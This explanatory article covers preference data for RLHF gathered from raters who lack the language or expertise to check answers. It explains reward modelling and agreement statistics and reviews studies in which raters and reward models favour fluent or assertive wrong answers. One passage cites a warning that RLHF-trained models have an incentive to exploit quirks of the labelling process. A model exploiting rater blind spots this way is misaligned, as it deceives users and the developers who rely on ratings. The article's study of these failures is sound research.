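# Preference data from raters who lack the language or expertise to check the answers

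## How ratings train a model, and what changes when raters cannot check

Preference data are records of which of two or more answers from an AI model a person judged better. Developers use them to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to compare models. The people who judge the answers, called raters, include crowdworkers, contractors at data-labelling firms, volunteers, and specialists hired for a degree or a language. Developers usually train on these data with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model to produce answers raters would prefer. RLHF is appealing because most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a perfect answer themselves, and because qualities such as tone have no single correct form that a programmer could specify.

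RLHF depends on raters being able to tell which answer is better. That is a fair assumption for many prompts, but when the answer is in a language the rater barely reads, or on a subject the rater never studied, a fluent wrong answer can beat a correct one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this "confidence bias" and lists it among the common errors in preference data. In mathematics and programming, developers can partly avoid the problem by having a computer check the final result. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a large preference dataset from Nvidia, points out that human feedback remains necessary wherever no such check exists.

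### From one comparison to a trained model

One prompt in PRISM, a public collection of human feedback on many language models, asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an early Google model, answered only "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was as of its last update, and advised checking recent sources. The rater chose GPT-4's answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses this comparison as its running example.

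A rater who follows South African politics could have made that choice because Ramaphosa was the right name. Someone who doesn't might have made the same choice based only on how the answers were written, since one was a bare name and the other a careful sentence. In both cases, the training record would contain the same prompt, winning answer and losing answer.

Developers then fit a reward model to thousands of such records. This is usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a rater prefers the first:

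P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The inverse formula, d = ln[P / (1 − P)], converts a share of votes into a score difference. Fitting the model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. For each comparison, the training program computes a penalty, −ln P(winner over loser), which is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.31 when the winner leads by one point. The probability and the penalty depend only on the score difference, so adding ten points to every score would not change them.

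The last stage is the reinforcement learning itself. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave an early full account of it, from an OpenAI project on summarising posts from the website Reddit. The model in training writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, so that the quantity to maximise is

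R = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, π₀ is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula and the same records, so raters' mistakes affect the resulting model too.

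After the rater chooses an answer, nobody checks the facts again during training. The reward model is trained to predict raters' choices, and it can do that very well. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested this at the AI company Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When their reward model scored one answer above another by a given margin, the share of crowdworkers who preferred the higher-scored answer was close to the share the formula predicts. A well-calibrated score of this kind carries only as much information about correctness as the crowdworkers' choices did.

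In the same project, Anthropic researchers wrote two replies to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admitted to not knowing and suggested a web search. The other was confident and well organised, but said that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of them to win. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270.) The reward models strongly favoured the second reply. Bai and colleagues caution that the models had trained only on machine-written answers, which may explain part of the failure. This was the worst of three such cases in their test set, and in all three the models preferred a polished reply containing misleading information to an admission of ignorance.

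### Language, subject, and time

Raters can fail to check an answer for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ accordingly.

A rater may not know the language of an answer well enough to check it. Someone with school French can perhaps see that a French answer is on topic, but miss that it is ungrammatical or rude. Someone who knows no French has little to judge by except length and layout. Wang and colleagues told raters to flag and skip any task that needed fluency in a language other than the ones they were working in.

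A rater may not know the subject but can still read every sentence, which makes the lack of expertise harder for both the rater and the employer to notice than a language gap. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which combined human and machine labelling, found language models more efficient and reliable than its human annotators on reasoning tasks, and noted that annotators may not be experts in every type of mathematics or coding problem.

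A rater may also have the knowledge to check an answer but lack the time or the sources. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work, which anyone could have discovered by clicking on them. How raters are paid probably matters here. The Anthropic team found it easier to encourage very high-quality work on a platform where they could pay by the hour than on one that pays by the task, although the second produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of the total.

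Access to a search engine helps most with this last problem. It helps somewhat with unfamiliar subjects if the rater knows what to search for and can judge the results, but it does little for a rater who cannot read the answer. Wang and colleagues let raters search but not use language models, and asked them to explain each choice in 10 to 50 words, which at least gives a reviewer something to inspect.

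RLHF's early success came on a task that largely avoided all these difficulties. Stiennon and colleagues used only English posts from Reddit forums that the general population could understand, and they paid raters by the hour. They defined accuracy as agreement with the post, which raters could see on their screens. Their results are good evidence that RLHF works when raters can check the answers, but little evidence of how well it would work for a question in Amharic about drug interactions.

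Since the 1960s, survey researchers have studied how people respond when they have no basis for an answer, and they usually find that people answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to AI training. They note that results shift dramatically when a questionnaire adds an "I don't know" option, and that time pressure encourages snap judgments. When they removed the least consistent raters from a set of harmfulness ratings, the majority verdict reversed for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much a majority label can depend on whose answers are counted, though it does not measure ignorance, because the ratings concerned values more than facts. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends letting raters mark an item as impossible to annotate. Google, by contrast, does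 not let raters of its Gemini models skip a prompt for lack of expertise.

### When a rater's ignorance is a defect

Whether it matters that raters cannot check an answer depends on what the rating is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles a rater's judgment can play.

Under the *extension* model, raters try to answer as the designers would. Under the *evidence* model, their judgments are evidence about a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, or about a community's views, such as what its members would find offensive. Under the *authority* model, raters have a right to decide, much as jurors or legislators do, because they represent the people the decision affects.

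When ratings are used as evidence about facts, raters' ignorance makes that evidence worse. Coyne gives medication dosage as an example and concludes that designers should choose raters for their expertise, and may exclude people without it. When ratings are used as evidence about community views, designers need a representative sample, since a panel of linguists would be a poor guide to what ordinary speakers find offensive. The authority model also calls for representative raters, chosen at random and without any test of knowledge. Under the extension model, raters need to reproduce the designers' judgment. This takes no special knowledge if the designers only want a cheerful tone, but if they want true answers, Coyne observes that the extension model takes on the requirements of the evidence model, and they need raters who can recognise a true answer.

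A rater who does not know the language is poorly suited to all of these roles. Someone who cannot read Tamil, for example, has no taste in Tamil prose for the ratings to record and cannot represent Tamil speakers in a decision about it.

Most preference data come from a single question, such as which answer is better or more helpful. That question covers correctness, clarity, tone and length at once, so a rater who cannot judge correctness chooses based on the rest. The choice is decent evidence about style, but the reward model learns from it as if it measured overall quality. Coyne recommends splitting the question into its parts and recruiting different raters for each.

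Most users cannot check the answers either, so lay raters probably predict well how satisfied users will be on the day. But people who ask about a dosage want the correct one, and they ask because they do not know it. If they pick the wrong answer out of two, they have misjudged which answer serves them, and training on that choice gives them more of what they did not want.

### What agreement statistics measure

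Developers who want to show that their ratings are sound usually report inter-rater agreement, or how often two raters give the same verdict on the same item. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported that raters agreed 72.6% of the time and called this quite high. Stiennon and colleagues' raters agreed 72% of the time.

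Raw percentages flatter the raters, because two people tossing coins over two options agree half the time. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two equally likely options, 72% agreement gives a kappa of (0.72 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.44. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. By a rule of thumb in computational linguistics, data with a kappa of at least 0.8 is fit for use, and data with a kappa below 0.67 is suspect.

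The agreement figure also depends on what the developers removed before they computed it. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Three to five people rated each item on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. The team kept the three ratings closest to each other, discarded items on which even those three were far apart, and then measured agreement. They acknowledge that this filtering is part of the reason for the high value. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most major RLHF papers report no agreement statistics in their methods sections.

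Even a high, honestly computed kappa does not show that the ratings are correct. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, the field's standard survey, describes the underlying assumption that data are reliable if the people labelling them can be shown to agree. Reliability here means that another group of similar raters would give similar answers. Validity, meaning that the answers measure what they are supposed to measure, is separate. Ten raters who know no Tamil and always choose the longer Tamil answer will agree perfectly. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about single raters, noting that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check while rating something other than what the designers intended.

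Checking raters' choices against gold labels, which are verdicts the designers believe to be correct, comes closer to testing correctness, but the check is only as reliable as the people who wrote the labels. Researchers and crowdworkers at Anthropic agreed on about 63% of comparisons, but this figure doesn't show which group was right when they disagreed.

For training, the kind of error matters more than the amount. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) showed that machine learning can tolerate quite unreliable labels as long as the disagreements look like random noise. When the disagreements follow a pattern, such as a liking for fluent prose, the model learns that pattern as if it were real.

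### A mixed pool of raters

A worked example makes the difference concrete. Its numbers are illustrative and come from no study. Answer A is correct and plainly written. Answer B is fluent and wrong. Qualified raters, who can check, pick A 90% of the time. Unqualified raters, going by style, pick A 30% of the time. If a share c of the pool is qualified, a rater drawn at random picks A with probability

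P(A) = 0.9c + 0.3(1 − c) = 0.3 + 0.6c

This is below one half whenever c is below one third, in which case B wins. The table's third column converts P(A) into the score difference that a Bradley-Terry reward model would learn. The fourth column gives the chance that a majority of three randomly drawn raters picks A, and the fifth gives the chance that two randomly drawn raters agree.

| Share qualified (c) | P(A) | Learned score difference, A minus B | Majority of three picks A | Two raters agree |
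|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.85 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | −0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | +0.66 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.90 | +2.20 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

At c = 0.2 the reward model scores the wrong answer 0.32 points higher. Collecting more comparisons from the same pool would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. The basic formula assumes that all raters choose in the same way, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences between raters can bias the scores. Some researchers therefore estimate each rater's competence along with the scores, but the standard method counts every vote equally. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares this equal weighting to a hidden social welfare function, a rule for combining people's preferences that nobody has explicitly chosen.

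Taking the majority vote of three raters makes matters worse. With P(A) = 0.42, the chance that at least two of three pick A is 3 × 0.42² × 0.58 + 0.42³, or about 0.38. With five raters it drops to 0.35. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent voters is more accurate than a single voter if each is right more often than not, and less accurate if each is wrong more often than not. In the summarisation project, where raters could check the summaries, taking the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

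The agreement column does not show which pools get the answer wrong. Two raters from the wholly unqualified pool agree 58% of the time, more often than two raters from the pool with c = 0.6, even though the latter pool gets the answer right. If unqualified raters preferred fluency more strongly and picked B 90% of the time, they would agree with each other exactly as often as the specialists do.

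Reinforcement learning can then turn a small majority among raters into near certainty in the model. According to Liu and colleagues, training with the penalty tends towards a model whose odds of giving A rather than B are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(d/β). Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1, a value that Stiennon and colleagues used in one of their runs. At c = 0.2, the trained model would give the correct answer about 4% of the time, although 42% of raters had preferred it. At c = 0.6, it would give the correct answer more than 99% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of this limit but shifts the model in the same direction. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper, warned that models trained this way have an incentive to exploit the peculiarities of the labelling process.

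The share c depends on the prompt as well as the pool of raters. For the same hundred people, c might be 0.9 on a question about cooking and 0.05 on one about tax law in Vietnam. The average across prompts can therefore be high even if, on some prompts, nearly every vote comes from someone who cannot check the answers.

The result also depends heavily on how unqualified raters choose. If they chose at random instead of following style, P(A) at c = 0.2 would be 0.58 and the learned difference would be +0.32 instead of −0.32. Random votes dilute the specialists' votes but favor neither answer, so any share of specialists above zero keeps A ahead. If unqualified raters pick the correct answer at a rate u below 0.5, the share of specialists needed to bring P(A) to 0.5 is (0.5 − u) / (0.9 − u). This share is one in nine when u is 0.45, one in three when u is 0.3, and one half when u is 0.1.

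## An experiment with planted errors

Researchers need pairs of answers with known errors to measure how often unqualified raters still pick the correct answer. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) made such pairs by planting the errors.

They started with 80 questions that another team had written to test chatbots. They dropped mathematics, coding and numerical estimation because checking those answers takes expertise, and role-play and creative writing because judgments of them are subjective. That left 40 questions they thought the general public could easily understand, such as how best to deal with stress.

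GPT-4 then answered each question in six ways: correctly, with one minor factual error, with about three minor errors, with about three major errors, as an advanced learner of English who makes spelling mistakes, and as an intermediate learner who makes many grammatical mistakes. It wrote each answer at about 100 words and again at about 50, for twelve versions in all. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. On the stress question, one answer with minor errors recommended ten hours of sleep and meditation with a professional called John Zen. An answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. GPT-4 sometimes left out errors it was told to make, so Wu and Aji read every answer and edited where necessary.

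Pairing each version with the eleven others, in both orders on the screen, produced 5,280 comparisons. These were judged by 377 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. All were in the United States and had completed more than 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99%. They chose the better answer or declared a tie, and could not submit a verdict for the first 20 seconds. They averaged 14 verdicts each, or about one verdict per comparison. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged a sample of 200 comparisons, each judging ten in about 20 minutes. Wu and Aji call this second group experts, but selected them for their education and English, not for expertise in any subject. GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, also judged the answers.

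### The ratings

Wu and Aji summarised the verdicts as Elo ratings, a system from chess. Every version starts at 1,000 points. Before each comparison, the formula gives version A an expected score against version B:

E = 1 / [1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)]

R_A and R_B are the two current ratings. E is given by the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, with 174 Elo points to one point of reward-model score. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A's rating changes by 32 × (actual score − E), so a win over an equal opponent earns 16 points. The order of the comparisons affects the result, so Wu and Aji repeated the calculation 10,000 times in random orders.

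| Version | Crowdworkers | Degree-holders | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| One minor error, 50 words | 1002 | 964 | 988 | 997 |
| Several minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several minor errors, 50 words | 952 | 873 | 851 | 891 |
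| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Several major errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 | 710 | 782 |
| Spelling errors, 100 words | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Spelling errors, 50 words | 941 | 986 | 824 | 841 |
| Grammatical errors, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Grammatical errors, 50 words | 921 | 855 | 582 | 662 |

Crowdworkers rated every 100-word version above every 50-word version, regardless of errors. Long correct answers had the highest Elo rating, 1091. Long answers with several major errors were rated 1025, above short correct answers at 970. Under the Elo formula, a long correct answer has an expected score of 59% against a long answer with several major errors, while a short correct answer has an expected score of 42%. Using the degree-holders' ratings, the expected scores are 83% and 69%.

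Crowdworkers therefore slightly preferred the correct answer when both answers were the same length, but slightly preferred the false one when it was longer. In a mixed pool of crowdworkers and degree-holders, about 30% would have to be degree-holders for the short correct answer to be chosen as often as the longer false one.

The degree-holders also preferred longer answers. On average, halving an answer's length lowered its rating by 154 points among the degree-holders and 93 among the crowdworkers. Adding several major errors lowered it by 234 points among the degree-holders and 50 among the crowdworkers. Wu and Aji describe the degree-holders as the least biased towards length, based on how often each group chose the longer answer. The ratings don't support that, although 200 comparisons are too few to settle it. The clearer difference is that the degree-holders penalised major errors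 more than brevity, while the crowdworkers penalised brevity more.

Some of the preference for length is reasonable. Wu and Aji note that their scoring criteria included the level of detail, and a 50-word answer leaves things out. A reader might sensibly prefer a full answer with one wrong number to a sparse one with none, but a preference for the answer with ten cups of coffee is harder to defend.

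The model judges also weighted errors oddly. With GPT-4 as the judge, answers lost about 610 points for grammatical errors and about 500 for major factual errors. GPT-4 sometimes pointed out a long answer's factual errors in its written explanation but still chose that answer over a short correct one.

### How firm the numbers are

In the degree-holders' 200 comparisons, each version appeared about 33 times, and each pair of versions was compared only about three times. Wu and Aji defend the sample by citing the US Chess Federation, which considers 25 games enough to assess a player. By a rough calculation, a rating from 33 comparisons has a standard error of around 60 points. The degree-holders' gap of 270 points between long correct answers and long answers with major errors is well outside that margin, but their gap of 137 points between short correct answers and long, badly wrong ones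 could be chance. The crowdworkers' ratings are based on 880 comparisons per version and have a standard error nearer 12 points, or somewhat more because the same 40 questions recur throughout.

On the 200 comparisons that both groups judged, crowdworkers and degree-holders agreed with a kappa of only 0.08. Each comparison had just one verdict from each group, so Wu and Aji could not measure how well the members of either group agreed among themselves. The low kappa therefore doesn't establish a difference between the groups, since haphazard individual verdicts would produce the same figure. The degree-holders agreed hardly better with GPT-4 (0.09), even though both rated correct answers highest and marked major errors down heavily. This can happen because stray verdicts lower kappa but average out in the ratings. The only substantial agreement was between GPT-4 and Claude-1, at 0.51.

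### Scoring accuracy separately

The crowdworkers may have noticed the errors but given more weight to something else when they rated the answers. Wu and Aji tested this by asking for separate verdicts on the accuracy, helpfulness and language of each pair, and computing separate ratings for each criterion.

This helped GPT-4 a good deal. In its overall verdicts, it had scored long answers with several minor errors (1206) above short correct ones (1096). When it judged accuracy alone, it scored the long answers lower (993) than the short correct ones (1158). The crowdworkers did not improve, and Wu and Aji headed this part of their paper "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!" For accuracy, the crowdworkers scored short correct answers (963) about the same as short answers with several major errors (955), while the degree-holders scored them 1040 and 787.

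The comparison with GPT-4 is not quite fair to the crowdworkers, who answered all three questions on one screen, whereas GPT-4 received a separate prompt for each. When Wu and Aji put the three questions to GPT-4 in a single prompt, its accuracy ratings got worse, and answers with one minor factual error rose above short correct ones. The crowdworkers' answers to one question may likewise have influenced their answers to the others. This experiment therefore does not test Coyne's proposal to recruit different raters for each question.

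The language ratings suggest a simpler explanation, that the crowdworkers were probably not reading closely. They barely penalised grammatical errors even when rating language alone, giving long correct answers 1036 and long answers with many grammatical errors 991. One of the answers with errors included the sentence "You can too to connect with others so express your feelings". Most adults living in the United States could see that something is wrong with it.

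### Lack of knowledge or lack of effort

*Style Over Substance* is therefore weaker evidence about unqualified raters than its numbers make it seem. Wu and Aji deliberately removed the questions that require expertise, and a rater doesn't need medical training to doubt Floga. The crowdworkers could have caught many of the errors if they'd had time and a reason to look. The degree-holders had more schooling, but they were also recruited through a different channel and cost more to employ, and any of these differences could explain their better results. The experiment also doesn't show how specialists perform on questions in their own field.

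*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to isolating effort, because its raters had everything they needed in front of them. They read science fiction stories, averaging about 5,200 words, and decided whether each story supported a highlighted clause in a summary of it. For a qualification test, the researchers altered half the clauses by inserting a negation or swapping a name, and made sure that the story no longer supported them.

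Mechanical Turk workers with the site's "Master's" qualification, which is awarded for good past work and is not a university degree, got 62% right, while guessing would have scored 50%. Freelancers with professional writing experience, found on the hiring site Upwork, got 90%. Agreement among three raters, measured with Fleiss's kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two people, was 0.15 for the first group and 0.71 for the second. A rater who properly checked about a quarter of the clauses and guessed the rest would score 62%, and one who checked four fifths would score 90%.

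Subject knowledge cannot explain this gap, because all the relevant facts were in the story. Reading skill may explain part of it. Pay and working conditions may explain more, since the freelancers earned at least 15 dollars an hour for the test and knew that a longer job depended on it.

Experiments with careless raters are still useful for understanding unqualified ones, because neither group checks the facts before choosing and both have the same surface features to judge by.

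### Confident wording

Length is one such feature. Another is the confidence of the wording, which Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) investigated in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* after measuring how much factual errors affect an overall score.

In the first experiment, one group of crowdworkers marked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, and a different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions, mostly written by four language models of the time. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the material in the prompt lowered them much less. The regression included only errors that the first group had noticed, so it could not measure the effect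 of errors that everyone missed.

Hosking and colleagues also included texts that answered a different prompt. Raters scored these below the accompanying text more than 97% of the time, which shows that nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked the misplaced texts as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge factuality regardless of the prompt. A bad overall impression had apparently influenced their factuality judgments.

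For the second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions about style. One was to answer cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another was to answer authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers then marked the answers for errors, and the three researchers carefully checked a subset. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

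| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers and the fewest in the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers got this order backwards. They reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in the cautious answers and at about one eleventh of it in the assertive ones.

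The researchers' column should be read with some caution because they checked 300 answers across five styles, so 24.6% and 12.5% represent roughly fourteen and six answers. They also knew what they were testing, and describe their ratings as not strictly unbiased. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. None of this comes close to explaining why crowdworkers found errors in only 2.2% of the assertive answers.

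The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and median pay was above £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, a rater had to read both answers and look for seven kinds of error in each. Raters can judge a sentence's tone almost instantly, so under these conditions they probably relied on it instead of searching.

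Technical vocabulary had no comparable effect. Crowdworkers found factual errors in 5.1% of answers in simple language and 4.4% of those in complex language, a difference too small to be significant.

Overall scores rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness may raise scores, but that raters may also find an answer more assertive because they already consider it good. They add that Llama 2, a Meta model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

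Asking raters to look for errors before giving an overall score strengthened the link between the errors and the score. This is an easy improvement to a rating form, but it can only help with errors that raters can find.

### Later studies with stronger models

By the time Wu and Aji presented their paper at COLING in January 2025, the models they had tested were well behind the best available. A rater today is unlikely to see an error as obvious as Floga, and subtler errors should be harder to catch without expertise. The most similar later experiment varied style without planting factual errors, and its results do not fully fit the idea that raters simply like long answers.

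In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers to be longer while changing nothing else. Raters preferred the longer version only 33.7% of the time, while reward models trained on a widely used collection of preference data chose it 60.1% of the time. When the rewrite added needless jargon instead, raters chose it in 20.9% of cases and the reward models in 47.5%. The exception was lists, which raters liked about as much as the reward models did.

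These raters worked under better conditions than Wu and Aji's. They were recruited through Prolific, had passed its test for AI tasks, earned about 15 dollars an hour, judged at most three pairs per study, and had to justify each choice in writing. Wu and Aji's long answers contained more advice than their short ones, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues added only padding. The two results are consistent if raters value extra content and can recognise padding, but do not check whether the extra content is true. In a further test, Bharadwaj and colleagues rated vague answers to research questions themselves, because the questions often required specialist knowledge.

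When people compare answers to their own questions, longer answers still tend to win. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from the public on pairs of answers by models with web search. They added the difference in length to a Bradley-Terry model and estimated a coefficient of 0.334, where zero would mean no association. For simple factual look-ups, the coefficient was 0.156. *Search Arena* is observational, so the longer answers may also have been better.

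The votes on citations are more troubling, because voters rewarded irrelevant sources almost as much as relevant ones even though they could have clicked on the links. In a subset of 800 conversations, citations that supported the claim beside them had a coefficient of 0.285, and citations irrelevant to the claim had one of 0.273. Anthropic's crowdworkers similarly favoured broken web addresses in 2022, but here the voters were the people who wanted the answer.

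Results from questions about scientific literature are more encouraging. *SciArena* (2025), a public voting platform for such questions, reports a length coefficient of 0.141 and a clear preference for citations that support the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also finds that human judges penalise answers whose in-text citations do not match the reference list. A reader can spot this mismatch without knowing the subject. In the same data, however, length had an estimated effect of 21.4 percentage points on an answer's chance of winning.

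Limited evidence suggests that formatting influences people less than it influences model judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers and chose the version with headings, bullets or similar markup 57% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split. Four of five model judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also uses false claims, presented as advice from either a language model or another person. The models' messages were about four times as long as the human ones, and participants rated the models as more persuasive and more reliable. The persuasive advantage of arguing for the true answer was clearer for human advisers than for the models.

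## Lay readers and specialists on specialist questions

Wu and Aji left out questions that take expertise to answer. To find out what expertise adds, researchers need to include such questions and hire people who know the subject. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues did both in seven fields: biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing and history.

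### Specialists in seven fields

The specialists came from Upwork, and each had at least a bachelor's degree in their field and some experience working in it, such as teaching. Thirty-five candidates took a paid trial, and 13 qualified and wanted to continue. Biology and history had three specialists each, physics and economics had two each, and the other fields had one each.

The 140 questions, 20 per field, came from two Reddit forums, one for simple explanations and one for history. For 75 questions, the specialists compared an answer by OpenAI's GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with a popular answer by a Reddit user. For the other 65, they compared a popular human answer with a less popular one. They chose the better answer and explained their choice in a paragraph. They earned $3.25 per question and reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each, which works out to between $6.50 and $13 an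 hour. The 260 judgments cost $845. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had probably spent less than three minutes on a typical pair.

The specialists preferred GPT-3's answer to the human one 61.8% of the time, averaged over the seven fields. The figure was 90% in economics and in law but only 24% in history, where the human answers were much longer. History also had the most judgments, so the specialists chose GPT-3's answer in only about 54% of all individual judgments.

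Reddit upvotes are a rough measure of which answer lay readers prefer in the pairs of human-written answers. Specialists preferred the more upvoted answer 62.4% of the time on average, but only 50% in physics and 40% in computing. Each of those two fields had only ten such pairs, and some of the voters may have been specialists.

### The reasons raters gave

Xu and colleagues then compared the specialists' explanations with those of the raters for WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that searched the web and wrote answers with references. The WebGPT raters were not specialists in the subjects they judged, but they could read the passages an answer cited. Explaining their choices was optional. The researchers drew 50 explanations at random from each group and noted which of nine qualities each one mentioned and which had decided the choice.

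The specialists mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of their explanations, and the WebGPT raters in 20 of theirs. Completeness (whether an answer deals with every part of the question) was decisive in 12 of the specialists' explanations and 6 of the WebGPT raters'. The WebGPT raters were far more likely to base their choice on conciseness or specific detail, which a reader can judge without knowing the subject. Both groups based their choice on ease of understanding more often than on any other quality.

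One question was whether the body absorbs all blood clots, how, and whether location matters. A Reddit user with a clotting disorder replied that blood dissolves clots over time and that blood thinners speed this up. GPT-3 replied that some clots persist, and that those in veins usually break down more slowly than those in arteries. The specialist marked down the human answer because blood thinners cannot break down clots. They stop clots from growing and new ones from forming, while the body dissolves existing clots. A lay reader has little reason to doubt the Reddit user's claim and some reason to believe it, since it comes from a patient who takes the drug. GPT-3's answer also contained a small error. It said the body's "natural clotting mechanism" breaks clots down, but a separate process called fibrinolysis does this.

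Specialist knowledge helped less with a question about why people go bald on top but keep the hair at the sides. GPT-3 gave two causes, a hormone and sun exposure, while the Reddit user gave a single theory about tension in the scalp. The specialist chose GPT-3's answer because it covered more, and added that most balding is hereditary, which neither answer had mentioned. But sun exposure is not an established cause of this kind of baldness, so the answer looked more complete partly because it included a doubtful claim.

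A WebGPT rater made a similar choice between two answers on why the solar system is flat. Both answers correctly cited the conservation of angular momentum, but the longer one also attributed Pluto's tilted orbit to its "low gravity and isolated orbit". Astronomers usually attribute the tilt to Neptune's influence. The rater preferred the longer answer for its detail and did not mention Pluto.

These examples are more informative than the counts, which don't isolate the effect of expertise. The two groups judged different questions, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The specialists also had instructions to quote and explain any factual errors and to note any part of the question that an answer missed. Their explanations averaged 174 words, against 46 for the WebGPT raters, so they could mention more qualities. The difference between the completeness counts, 12 and 6 out of 50, could also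 be due to chance.

The two groups also meant different things by "accuracy". One specialist objected that an answer wrongly called humans more complex than animals. A WebGPT rater objected that an answer's sources did not support its claim about pi bonds, a type of chemical bond. A rater can compare a claim with a cited passage without knowing chemistry, but this check misses errors in the passage and claims without citations.

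The specialists favored longer answers at least as much as the WebGPT raters did. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the specialists' choice in 68% of pairs, compared with 57% for the WebGPT raters when both answers came from a model and 52% when one came from a person. The longer answers may well have been more complete, which is what the specialists said they wanted.

It is hard to tell how much a reward model could learn about specialists' judgment from lay ratings. Xu and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-3 model to predict the WebGPT raters' choices, and it agreed with the specialists 69% of the time, hardly better than picking the longer answer. The specialists agreed with each other about 80% of the time.

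The specialists' agreement with each other, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history, with biology and physics at about 0.5. All four values are below the usual threshold of 0.67. Some of the disagreement was about priorities. For example, two physics specialists disagreed about comparing the way a loudspeaker plays several frequencies at once to ocean waves. One rejected the comparison as technically wrong, and the other preferred it because it was easy to picture.

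### Laypeople and physicians on the same answers

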